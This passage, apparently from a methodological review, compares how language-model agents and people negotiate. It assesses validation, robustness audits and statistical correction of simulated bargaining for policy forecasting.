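| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 94.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning models agreed in between 41.5 and 95.5 percent of these games, without a notebook and despite a saboteur. The total failure of reasoning agents in Andric's cases therefore arises from combining such models with that particular protocol, and is not a general property of the models. Agents may find it easier to finish when they vote on a complete deal than in an open exchange of amendments, and they can use numerical minimums to judge when an offer is good enough.

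Reasoning lowered the rate of agreement for both models that allow a comparison, as it did in the runs that combined it with the notebook. But many of the deals made without reasoning gave a party less than it would have received by walking away. If we leave those deals out, Grok reached agreement in about 36 percent of games without reasoning and 41.5 percent with it, and GPT-5.4 Mini in about 32 percent without and 81 percent with it. Reasoning mainly prevented deals that a party should have refused. People sometimes accept such deals too, and since Sarker and colleagues had no human players, we cannot tell from their results which setting is closer to human behaviour.

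The agents in these games could usually work out who the saboteur was, but giving them trust scores based on earlier games did not by itself significantly raise agreement. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, Grok's rate of agreement rose by as much as 23 points over games without any scores. Scores fixed at the same value for everyone did not reproduce this gain. Like the notebook, the explanation changed how often the parties settled without changing their interests or the fallback.

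Even the rule for recognizing an agreement can change how many are counted. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 unstructured negotiations, 3 of which an automatic check classified as failures. In two of these, the agents had clearly agreed on a division but had not written the word "ACCEPT" in the way the program required. Andric's fixed action labels avoid this problem but create a similar one. Gemini's plain agents kept labelling their turns as counter-proposals even while the wording of their messages moved somewhat closer together, so human readers might have seen progress in talks that the labels recorded as rigid.

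*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that groups of simulated agents tend to drift into consensus where real people would keep disagreeing. It also found that a single prompt covering all the parties and including concrete precedents predicted whether AI policies would pass, and whom they would affect, better than separate agents playing each role. For a ministry that only wants a forecast, simulating the conversation may be less accurate as well as more expensive.

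Two studies provide some of the missing groundwork. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, which repeats an earlier experiment with simulated stakeholders, adds a baseline in which the agents cannot communicate, to test whether they need to communicate to succeed. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, built games from the documents of a climate negotiation exercise, so the parties' interests have a basis outside the researchers' own ideas. Neither study provides human groups who negotiate the same case, under the same rules and with the same authority waiting to decide, and Andric's screen needs this comparison most.

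## How simulated bargaining compares with human bargaining

Several research teams have put people and language models into the same negotiation. These negotiations are simpler than Andric's cases, which no group of people has negotiated. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Similar results from different offers

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 Americans online to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Games used two, three or four colours, and each player started with ten chips of each. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and a computer drew each player's private value for every other colour at random, between $0.10 and $1.00. Someone who valued blue chips at $0.20 could profit by trading them to someone who valued them at $0.90. Each player proposed three trades, which the other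 two could accept or decline. Participants played two games and received their gains from one of them as a cash bonus.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both May 2024 versions) and a Bayesian agent then played the same 144 games from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agent is a conventional program that lists the values the other players might have, removes those that conflict with each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. Each game had only one kind of player, either people or copies of the same agent. The table shows the three-colour game. Possible gains are the most a group could earn in total without leaving anyone worse off.

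| Players | Share of possible gains | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered for each chip requested (median, accepted trades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian agent | 80% | $3.17 | 0.9 |

GPT-4o's groups earned about as much as the human groups but bargained differently. GPT-4o typically offered eight chips in return for five, and the copy that accepted got most of the gain. The other copies accepted readily. People typically offered one chip for one chip and were refused more often. Each GPT-4o player did well only because it received offers as generous as those it made, so it would probably have earned less in a group with people. A ministry that compared only total gains would miss this and consider GPT-4o a good stand-in for people.

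Qian and colleagues interpret the one-for-one offers as a sign that people care about fairness. When participants described their strategies, 56 answers mentioned collaboration and 112 mentioned profit. One-for-one is also the easiest trade to think of, and participants reported about the same mental effort with four colours as with two, which suggests they were using a rule of thumb. The chip counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the chips' values are private and an equal swap can earn one player much more money than the other.

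The prompts told the models to "make as much money as possible" and never to propose a trade at a loss, so the experiment shows how the models bargained as solvers, not how well they could imitate people. They were not good solvers. In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted proposals lost the proposer $0.31 on average. Two smaller, later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered one chip for one chip about 90 percent of the time. That is closer to the typical human ratio than GPT-4o's offers were, but groups of these models earned much less than people did.

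Models and people also reach different prices when they haggle over a house. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 100 negotiations by each of four small OpenAI models with data from an earlier experiment on people. The same model played both buyer and seller. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit.

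The median human deal was $230,000, halfway between the limits. The median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano. Limiting the parties to exchanging numbers moved these medians by at most $500.

Shah and colleagues take the human result as evidence that people can infer the other side's position. But both parties saw a list of recent nearby sales. The house was 1,846 square feet, and the list included a 1,715-square-foot house that sold for $213,300 and an 1,875-square-foot house that sold for $233,600. Interpolating by size gives about $229,900, so people could have reached the midpoint by estimating the house's value.

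The models' prices may also partly reflect their instructions. In versions of the negotiation where one side had more bargaining power, the prompts gave the buyer a target of $225,000 whether the buyer's position was strong or weak. If buyers in the main comparison had the same target, they had a reason to hold out for that price. GPT-4.1 nano provides better evidence that models can neglect bargaining power. With full information about the house, its median deal was $235,000 in five of the six versions, including one where the buyer had other houses to choose from and was in no hurry. However, no people played these versions.

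### Timing and rigidity of concessions

Negotiators may hold firm at first, concede quickly and then hold firm again. Shah and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each party's offers,

y = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where y is the offer on turn x. The curve is centred on d, which they treat as the party's anchor. The party moves by 2b in total, a sets how abruptly it moves, and c sets when. Burstiness, their measure of how fast concessions come at their peak, is |a| × b after rescaling both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations. The rigidity index is

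1 − 1.32/(|a|T),

where T is the number of turns. The fraction is the share of the negotiation that the party spends conceding at two-thirds of its top speed or more. (Shah and colleagues give half the top speed as the threshold, but that would require 1.76 instead of 1.32.) Over six turns, an abrupt concession with a = 1 gives a rigidity of 0.78, and a gradual one with a = 0.3 gives 0.27.

When the parties negotiated in words, human sellers had a rigidity of 0.72, and simulated sellers ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Human buyers had a rigidity of 0.64, compared with 0.008 to 0.39 for simulated buyers. Only the simulated sellers, therefore, seem to time their concessions roughly as people do.

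The rigidity index is a poor measure of how much a party conceded. GPT-4.1 mini's buyers had the lowest rigidity, which Shah and colleagues interpret as excessive compliance. Yet their typical anchor and final price were both $225,000, the best price a buyer could get. A buyer who barely moves has no burst of concessions, so the formula can rate that buyer as flexible. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns on which a party repeats its offer or refuses to concede, and by that definition the same buyer would be extremely rigid. The negotiations lasted only about five or six turns, too few to estimate four numbers for each party reliably. The settlement prices are much stronger evidence than the fitted curves that the simulated bargainers differ from people.

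### Strategy, anger and walking away

Simulated negotiators can use the same tactics as people but reach different outcomes. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha et al., 2025) compared 248 human role-plays of a dispute with 250 simulated ones from each of four models. In the dispute, a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew complains that the seller sent the wrong one. The two have insulted each other in online reviews, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and who should apologise. Kwon and colleagues gave each simulated party a personality and priorities drawn to match those of the human participants.

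Kwon and colleagues used a program to rate the anger in every message from 0 to 1. They measured the amount of anger by the area under the curve of these ratings, and this area averaged 0.286 for people. They compared how anger rose and fell using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to line them up and then measures the remaining distance between them. Two disputes in which anger rises and then falls therefore count as similar even if it rises a few turns later in one of them.

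To measure strategy, Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort statements into nine types, such as threats, appeals to rules, proposals and concessions. Its labels were right 81 percent of the time in a sample that people checked. The researchers then compared how often each type occurred in two dialogues, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m),

where p and q are the two sets of shares, m is their average and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap, so it stays finite even if one party never makes a threat.

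Two human dialogues diverged by 0.127 on average. A model's strategy gap is the difference between that figure and the average divergence between its dialogues and human ones. The anger gaps also compare each model with the human average.

| Players | Strategy gap | Gap in amount of anger | Gap in course of anger | Average rounds | Walked away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | 5.5 | 13% |
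| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.018 | 0.367 | 0.363 | 7.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.103 | 0.183 | 0.195 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.465 | 8.3 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.102 | 0.212 | 0.345 | 11.6 | 53% |

Claude's mix of strategies was by far the closest to people's, but its parties were also the angriest, and they never walked away. GPT-4.1 mini had the largest strategy gap, yet its parties walked away at the rate closest to people's, and chance could explain the remaining difference. If the ministry ran 200 talks at these rates, 26 would fail with people, none with Claude and 106 with Gemini. Comparing strategies would not have shown the ministry which model to use for estimating how many talks fail.

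A small strategy gap also doesn't guarantee that a model's strategies vary as people's do. Suppose the share of threats in human dialogues has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average squared difference between two human dialogues is then 10² + 10² = 200. If every simulated dialogue has a share 10 points above the human average, the average squared difference between simulated and human dialogues is also 200. Subtracting one average from the other gives a gap of zero, even though the simulation has no variation and the wrong average share. Subtraction can hide the same two errors when the gap is measured with Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of squared differences.

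### One model or separate agents

In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, Sreedhar and Chilton tested whether a simulation improves when each party is a separate agent. They had GPT-3.5 and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 simulate five rounds of the ultimatum game over $1, with each player described as either greedy or fair. In one set-up, a single model wrote strategies for both players and then played all five rounds. In the other, two agents played each other without seeing each other's personality.

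In their GPT-4 simulations, Sreedhar and Chilton judged 87.5 percent of the 40 two-agent runs to be consistent with human behaviour, compared with 50 percent of the 40 single-model runs. The single model often wrote incomplete strategies. One greedy proposer, for example, planned how to raise its offer after a refusal but not what to do if the other player accepted.

These percentages come from checking the runs against rules that Sreedhar and Chilton drew up from the experimental literature, not from comparing them with a human distribution. Under the rules, a fair responder must at first accept 40 cents and refuse anything less, and a greedy one must refuse even an equal split. A simulation in which every fair responder behaved identically could score 100 percent, even though real people respond differently to the same offer. The scores therefore mainly measure whether the players stay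 in character. Both set-ups had to meet the same rules, so the advantage of separate agents is still credible.

The ministry would probably do better to give each party its own agent if it wants to watch the talks unfold. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* found that a single prompt predicted policy outcomes better than separate agents did. The two are compatible because predicting how a dispute will end does not require simulating the talks.

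### Studies that score who wins

Much of the research on negotiating models measures how much an agent can get. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a study that compared how well five leading models do when two agents bargain, though Yale did not name the models or the winner in its announcement. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition for *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents using prompts written by contestants. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has models run an online business and ranks them partly by how much of the bargaining range they keep when buying from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most (81 percent) and Kimi K2.6 the least (60 percent).

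Such scores help people choose an agent to bargain for them, but they do not measure how closely the agent resembles people. In the house negotiation, the two sides divide $10,000 whenever they agree. If people play both roles equally often and always agree, they get half of it on average, however they bargain. A perfect imitation of people would also get half against people. An agent that always settled at $230,000 would get the same average, as would one that settled at $225,000 or $235,000 with equal probability.

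A win rate also depends on the opponents. An accurate simulation of a person might beat GPT-4o's generous traders and lose to the Bayesian agent, while being equally human-like against both. The outcome can also depend on the role. When GPT-4o mini bargained with itself over the house, the buyers typically got the whole $10,000 and the sellers got nothing.

The studies that score performance often treat a failed deal as a loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the flagship models had no failed negotiations and fell only 1.11 percentage points short of full efficiency. They also moved closer to the equilibrium prediction by exploiting impatient sellers. In E-Commerce Bench, only 0.6 percent of completed sessions with honest suppliers (73 of 12,060) ended without a deal, although models also abandoned some sessions. These results are good for a purchasing agent, but a simulated farmers'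 union that almost never failed to agree would be a poor guide to whether real talks might collapse.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures how models bargain as well as what they earn. As a seller, o3 first asked for about three times its cost, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. Comparing these figures with those for people in the same game would show which opening is closer to human behaviour, which can't be determined by ranking the models by profit.

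Poor bargaining does not show that agents resemble people either. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2 percent of the time, but only 0.7 percent of the agreements were Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could have made one side better off without making the other worse off. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, yet 76.6 percent of the deals missed it. People make this mistake too, because they tend to assume that the other side's interests oppose their own. But choosing at random from the packages that both sides would accept gives about the same result, so the deals give no sign that the agents made this assumption. Cosentino and colleagues' models were also weak solvers, and this does not show that they were good samplers of human behaviour.

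### How often people fail to agree

The ministry needs a human failure rate to compare with its simulated one, and the available figures vary widely. In the ultimatum game, people reject about 16 percent of offers overall, but this average depends heavily on how much proposers offer. When offered a tenth of the money, people refuse 90 percent of the time, according to research that Sreedhar and Chilton cite, but they usually accept offers of 40 to 50 percent of the money.

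Refusal rates in simulated and human bargaining should be compared separately for each size of offer, because the overall rate also depends on what proposers offer. Suppose people refuse 90 percent of offers of a tenth and 5 percent of equal splits. If 13 percent of human proposers offer a tenth and the rest offer half, responders will refuse 0.13 × 0.90 + 0.87 × 0.05, or about 16 percent, of all offers. If simulated proposers always offer half, simulated responders who behave exactly like people will refuse only 5 percent. A researcher who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the simulated responders behave differently from people.

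Laboratory negotiations with several rounds have a similar problem. In Kritikos's experiments, the failure rate ranged from about 10 to 33 percent, depending on what happened if the parties did not agree. The 13 percent rate in Kwon's dispute falls within that range, but that dispute is between two people, while the ministry case involves four parties and a public decision.

Negotiated rulemaking by US agencies is a closer match. The main studies of it are Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) and Langbein and Kerwin's *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), and a figure often drawn from this research is full consensus in about a third of cases. A committee that settles every issue but one does not reach full consensus, so the two-thirds failure rate could be much lower if partial agreements counted as successes. To use the figure in a plausibility screen like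 Andric's, the ministry would have to apply the same definition of agreement to its simulated talks.

Even a carefully defined rate might not apply to the ministry's dispute. US law requires agencies to consider whether a committee is reasonably likely to reach consensus before setting one up, so officials tend to send committees the disputes they think can be settled. If committees would reach agreement in 60 percent of promising disputes and 20 percent of unpromising ones, and agencies send them only promising ones, the recorded rate will be 60 percent. A ministry that applied this rate to an unpromising dispute would overestimate the chance of agreement by a factor of three.

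Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn about how the parties reached an agreement. Negotiators have good reason to hide the worst deal they would accept, and much of the bargaining can take place in private meetings. The public record may contain the parties' opening positions and the final text but not who conceded first or what they got in return. The ministry could therefore compare the outcomes of its simulated talks with real ones much more easily than it could compare the concessions.

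There are also few cases, because agencies have seldom used the procedure. If 4 of 12 committees reached full consensus, the 95% Wilson interval for the consensus rate would run from 14 to 61 percent. Simulations with very different consensus rates could fall within that interval, and one that fell outside it might still be right for a dispute unlike those 12.

Laboratory experiments can supply more cases, but their participants have less at stake. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their role-players may not behave as people do in real disputes. The buyer's sick nephew was fictional, and neither side had a reputation to lose. Cash payments, as in the chip-trading game, give people a reason to care about the result, but anonymous participants do not have to defend their concessions to anyone afterwards. A union leader who has to do so might walk out of talks that he or she would settle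 in a laboratory.

### What a climate exercise contributes

Benac and colleagues built games with realistic interests, without access to private talks, by translating position papers from a climate negotiation exercise into parties, goals and possible commitments. Each party places its own value, positive or negative, on each goal. The researchers' interviews with professional negotiators suggested that large agreements usually grow out of many smaller deals, so the parties negotiate two at a time, and a commitment is binding once made.

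Some goals are worth nothing until every required commitment is made. Suppose a goal needs costly commitments from three countries and would benefit all of them. The first country to commit bears a cost and gains nothing unless the other two follow. A country that considers only its immediate payoff will refuse, and the goal will fail even though all three would have gained. A human delegation might refuse for the same reason, or because it distrusts the others.

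The players in the benchmark are algorithms with exact information about how much every party values every goal. One considers only the immediate payoff of a deal, another assumes that the goals it wants will be met anyway, and a third takes into account that others may harm it. Benac and colleagues score each method by how much it raises the parties' total payoff compared with not negotiating. In games small enough to solve exactly, they also add up how far each party's payoff is from what it would be under optimal play. No method does best in every kind of game.

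Both scores reward good strategy rather than resemblance to human behaviour. A method that reproduced a delegation's misplaced distrust would lose points whenever that distrust prevented a good agreement, even if the real delegation had missed the agreement for the same reason. The algorithms get the parties' preferences from the position papers, but the scores don't use what people agreed to in the exercise. With records of which commitments the participants made, and in what order, researchers could use the same games to test how well a method reproduces human bargaining.

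## What would validate a policy simulation

How closely a simulated negotiation must match human ones depends on what the ministry wants from it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, adopt the simulation researcher Robert Sargent's standard of operational validity, which requires a simulation's output to be accurate enough for its purpose in every situation where people intend to use it.

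Suppose the ministry's draft cap exempts small wells, and the staff want to know whether farms could get around it. They should simulate the farms with the strongest strategic player available. If a simulated farm replaces one large well with six small, exempt ones, a lawyer can confirm from the text of the rule that this is legal. It doesn't matter whether one simulated farm in two hundred found the loophole or all of them did, because a typical farmer might never think of it but would soon copy a neighbour who had. The search can miss loopholes, so finding none doesn't show that the draft has none.

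In a master's thesis from Delft, *Reproducing the “Flip a Coin or Vote” experiment* (Hutschemaekers, 2024), language models played a game in which groups of three choose a voting rule and then vote on a public project. GPT-4o consistently reported its true value for the project, while people lied more often. Hutschemaekers suggests that unusually rational players could help in designing institutions, because they may reveal how strategic players would exploit a rule. The experiment did not test this, and a player that reports truthfully under every rule would not reveal that a rule rewards lying.

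If the staff instead want to know how often the talks will fail, or how many farms will split their wells in the first year, they need simulated people who behave like real ones, because a lawyer can't check a forecast of 30 percent by reading the rule.

A simulation can also suggest ideas for others to test. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated the companies, regulators and funders that respond to published tests of AI models. In the simulation, keeping test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis, not a prediction. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, accept such exploratory uses under certain conditions, but think current methods can't support precise forecasts, including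 estimates of a policy's impact. The ministry's count of compromises is such a forecast, so it needs the most evidence.

### Different causes of the same failure rate

A simulation can match an aggregate result for the wrong reason, because different mechanisms can produce the same result. Modellers call this equifinality, and it was a problem for agent-based simulation long before language models. For example, Thomas Schelling's model produces segregated neighbourhoods from residents' preferences about their neighbours alone. Discriminatory lending can also produce segregated neighbourhoods, but it requires a different policy.

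Suppose 30 percent of past water talks failed, and two simulations reproduce that rate. Talks fail in the first because the parties misjudge one another's limits, and in the second because leaders refuse offers they find unfair. An independent estimate of how much water the farms need would prevent many failures in the first simulation but few in the second. The ministry can't choose between the simulations from the failure rate alone.

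*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) describes a strategy from ecology that addresses this problem. The modeller lists several patterns seen in the real system, preferably at different levels, and rejects any mechanism that cannot reproduce all of them together. The ministry's list might look like this.

| Pattern to check in past talks | If parties misjudge limits | If leaders refuse unfair offers |
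|---|---|---|
| Share of talks that fail | 30% | 30% |
| Failures when all sides give up about the same | About as common as elsewhere | Rare |
| Failures between parties who know each other well | Rare | About as common as elsewhere |

Several patterns can together be strong evidence even if each is weak alone. If there are 50 wrong mechanisms, each with a 20 percent chance of matching any one pattern by luck, about ten would match one pattern. On average, only 50 × 0.2³, or 0.4, would match three independent patterns. This holds only if the patterns are independent. Counting agreements adds nothing once the staff have counted failures, and neither does a pattern they obtained by adjusting the prompt until it appeared. In a working paper on validation, Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta list over-parameterisation among the open problems, since a model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost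 any record. Prompts make this worse because every word is adjustable.

*Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) compares three ways of using data. In indirect calibration, the modeller checks that the model reproduces broad patterns, then keeps only the settings under which it does. The Werker-Brenner approach first uses data and historical knowledge to set up the model, then tests its output. History-friendly modelling follows particular industries in detail and accepts even anecdotal evidence. A ministry with few past cases might choose this last approach, and if it builds its model around one dispute, it will have no data left to test the model.

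A footnote in the 2007 paper gives a more practical criterion, credited to an anonymous referee. Validation succeeds for a given policy question if the data narrow the possible models to a set that all give the same answer. Suppose three simulations fit everything the ministry knows about past talks. If they predict that a mediator would raise the agreement rate by 12, 15 and 18 points, the staff can hire one without knowing which simulation is right. If they predict 15, 2 and −5, the data have not settled the question. The criterion's reliability depends on which models are compared, though. Three prompts for the same language model probably share many of its errors, so their agreement would mean little.

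### Judging by believability

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 and found 35 studies that used several interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen of the studies relied only on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as the main form of validation. In 12 studies, a main method was to have judges, some of them language models, rate whether the output seemed plausible or human. In 14 studies, a main method was to point out that a well-known social pattern, such as conformity, had appeared.

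About half of the 35 studies in the review made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but that share may be an overestimate. The review counts Sreedhar and Chilton's ultimatum games as validated against human data, although they checked their runs against rules drawn from the literature rather than a distribution of human behaviour. One person classified all the studies, so the counts are approximate.

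Most of the studies also reported a single run, which cannot show how often an outcome occurs. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this partly to cost. In their example, 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls. At June 2025 prices, a run costs $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model and $100 with GPT-4.1, so the 1,000 runs needed to vary two settings would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the second figure as half a million, which does not follow from their prices.) A negotiation of fifteen turns needs about fifteen calls, so the ministry can easily afford hundreds of runs.

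### From plausible parties to valid outcomes

Taillandier and colleagues use the term "fluency fallacy" for the mistake of treating human-sounding language as evidence of human-like decisions. In one recent Turing test, judges who talked to both a person and GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time, so it is no longer surprising when a simulated union leader sounds convincing.

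Individual errors can also grow, shrink or cancel out when agents interact, a problem Taillandier and colleagues call the micro-to-macro validity gap. Suppose a deal needs the consent of four parties, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting the draft. All four would accept 41 percent of the time. If each simulated party instead has a 90 percent chance of accepting, the rate rises to 66 percent. The forecast would be 25 points too high, even though someone reading one simulated party's messages would hardly notice that it was slightly too agreeable.

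The forecast can be wrong even if each simulated party accepts as often as its real counterpart, because four copies of one model may react similarly to a draft. In the extreme case, they all accept or all refuse together, and 80 percent of the simulated talks succeed, almost twice the real rate. Testing the parties one at a time would not reveal this error.

Some researchers place language-model agents inside a conventional simulation with explicit rules for everything else. This makes the simulation easier to inspect, but Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous environment makes the agents' untested behaviour seem credible. For example, if the ministry connected its simulated farmers to a well-tested aquifer model, the resulting maps of water levels would look authoritative even if no real farmer would pump as the simulated ones did.

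### Robustness audits

A simulation's results should also hold under changes that ought not to affect them. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, 30 times per condition. Every prompt described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and only the layout of that description varied. When GPT-5.2 played both sides, agents with a bulleted description cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with a plain paragraph. The gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

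Other changes had smaller effects. Presenting the history of play differently hardly mattered, while describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation. The effect of moral terms might be realistic, since people also react to how a game is described. The effect of bullet points cannot be realistic, because people do not get their characters from formatted text.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes in how a simulation represents a situation from changes to the situation itself. In their other experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a simulated social network. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54 to 57 percent. A longer feed could also affect real people, so this result limits where a finding applies but does not discredit the simulation.

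They want the strength of an audit to match the claim, with modest checks for exploratory work and the strictest for policy. The researcher states the claim, registers which changes to try and what results would count as preserving it, and then reports where it held. The ministry's claim might be that a mediator raises the agreement rate. The staff could vary the layout of the prompts, the order in which parties speak and the language model. The claim could hold even if the agreement rate moved between 30 and 60 percent, as long as the mediator always raised it, but a forecast of the rate would not.

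An audit can rule out a simulation but cannot validate one. DeepSeek's insensitivity to layout doesn't mean that it cooperates as people do. Without the notebook, Andric's agents failed to agree at any sampling temperature, and this result failed the plausibility screen even though it was very stable.

### Replacing human data or correcting with it

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of drawing conclusions about people from simulated responses. A researcher can show that a model and people give similar results in one setting, then treat them as interchangeable in a related one. Or they can collect some human data on the question itself and use it to correct the model's answer.

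Ludwig and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models* that, for interchangeability, a model must be highly accurate and its errors must not distort the quantity being estimated. Suppose people reach agreement in 50 of 100 talks with fines for overpumping and in 50 of 100 without. A simulation predicts 90 of each hundred correctly. Its ten errors without fines all predict agreement in talks that failed, and its ten errors with fines all predict failure in talks that reached agreement. The simulation counts 60 agreements without fines and 40 with them, so the ministry would conclude that fines reduce the agreement rate by 20 percentage points, when they have no effect. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which predictions that were 90 percent accurate gave 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

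More runs do not remove a model's bias. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents cheap responses as a way to detect small effects. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, going from 100 responses to 1,000 raises the chance of detection from 52 percent to more than 99.9 percent. But by the same formula, if people show no effect and the model has a bias of 0.2 standard deviations, 1,000 simulated responses will almost certainly produce a false positive.

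### A worked correction

Suppose the ministry's simulated parties reach agreement in 80 percent of a very large number of runs. The staff also have 40 matched cases, drawn at random from the same population of disputes, that both a human group and the simulated parties have negotiated. The people reached agreement in 20 of them and the simulated parties in 30. Both reached agreement in 18 cases, only the simulated parties in 12, only the people in 2, and neither in 8.

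In the matched cases the simulation overstates agreement by 75 − 50 = 25 points. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 55 percent.

The margin of error depends on how much the difference between people and simulation varies between cases. The difference is −1 in the 12 cases where only the simulation agreed, +1 in the 2 where only people did, and 0 in the other 26. The average is −0.25 and the variance is 14/40 − 0.25² = 0.2875, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.2875/40), or about 17 points. The 40 human cases alone have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a margin of about 16 points, so the correction makes the estimate slightly less precise despite the large number of runs.

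To see why, let Y be the human outcome in a case and f the simulated one, with 1 for agreement and 0 for failure. Then

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f) = 0.25 + 0.1875 − 0.15.

Subtracting the simulated outcome f adds the simulation's own variation and removes only the variation it shares with people. The estimate becomes more precise only if twice the covariance exceeds Var(f). Here twice the covariance is 0.15 and Var(f) is 0.1875, so the estimate becomes less precise. The simulation produces too many agreements, but the loss of precision comes from how poorly it predicts which talks fail.

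Hullman and colleagues describe a refinement called prediction-powered inference, which applies only a fraction λ of the correction:

human rate − λ × (simulated rate in matched cases − simulated rate in all runs).

Setting λ to 1 gives the 55 percent above, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. With very many runs, the estimate is most precise when λ is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which is 0.4 in this example.

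| Method | Agreement rate | Margin (points) | Human cases that would give the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 human cases alone | 50% | ±15.5 | 40 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 55% | ±16.6 | 35 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.4) | 52% | ±14.5 | 45 |

Tuning therefore adds the equivalent of about five human cases. Gains in real applications have been similar. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was as informative as having at most 11,275 human decisions, and that the gains in two large surveys were up to 14 percent.

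*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for when correction is worthwhile. The number of human cases needed falls by a proportion of about R², the share of the variation in human outcomes that the simulation explains. The example's R² of 0.12 would reduce the human sample by about 12%, while an R² of 0.5 would halve it. The formulas become less reliable with fewer than 20 human cases.

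The correction removes a constant bias, and the margin narrows when the simulation better predicts which cases end in agreement. If the simulation's 30 agreements had included all 20 of the human ones, the totals would be the same, but the tuned margin would shrink to about 13 points, which is what 60 human cases would give. The staff could also simulate each matched case many times and use the share of runs that end in agreement, which removes some of the random variation in f. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier pairs of human and simulated answers to predict which questions will be hardest to correct, and collecting more human responses for those questions.

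Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias would still want the simulated data. For a single agreement rate, the ministry probably would not. Simulation may be more useful earlier, for choosing which few of thirty draft rules to test on people, though it can still lead the ministry to pick the wrong ones. In one set of experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, simulations predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both errors were on smaller effects.

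### New rules and remembered outcomes

All these corrections assume that the new disputes resemble the ones with human data, but a new policy is meant to change how people behave. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the new one.

In Kritikos's bargaining experiments, bringing in an arbitrator raised the failure rate from about 10 percent to a third. A simulation that had only learned to fail 10 percent of the time would match the failure rate without an arbitrator but badly underestimate it with one. To predict the change, the simulation would have to represent why people hold out, and past outcomes under one rule are not enough to test whether it does.

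Tests on historical cases have another weakness, because the language model's training data may include the outcomes. Suppose the ministry tests its simulation on 20 well-known disputes. The model reproduces 12 outcomes from its training data and gets half of the other 8 right by chance. It scores 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, although it would do no better than a coin toss on a new dispute.

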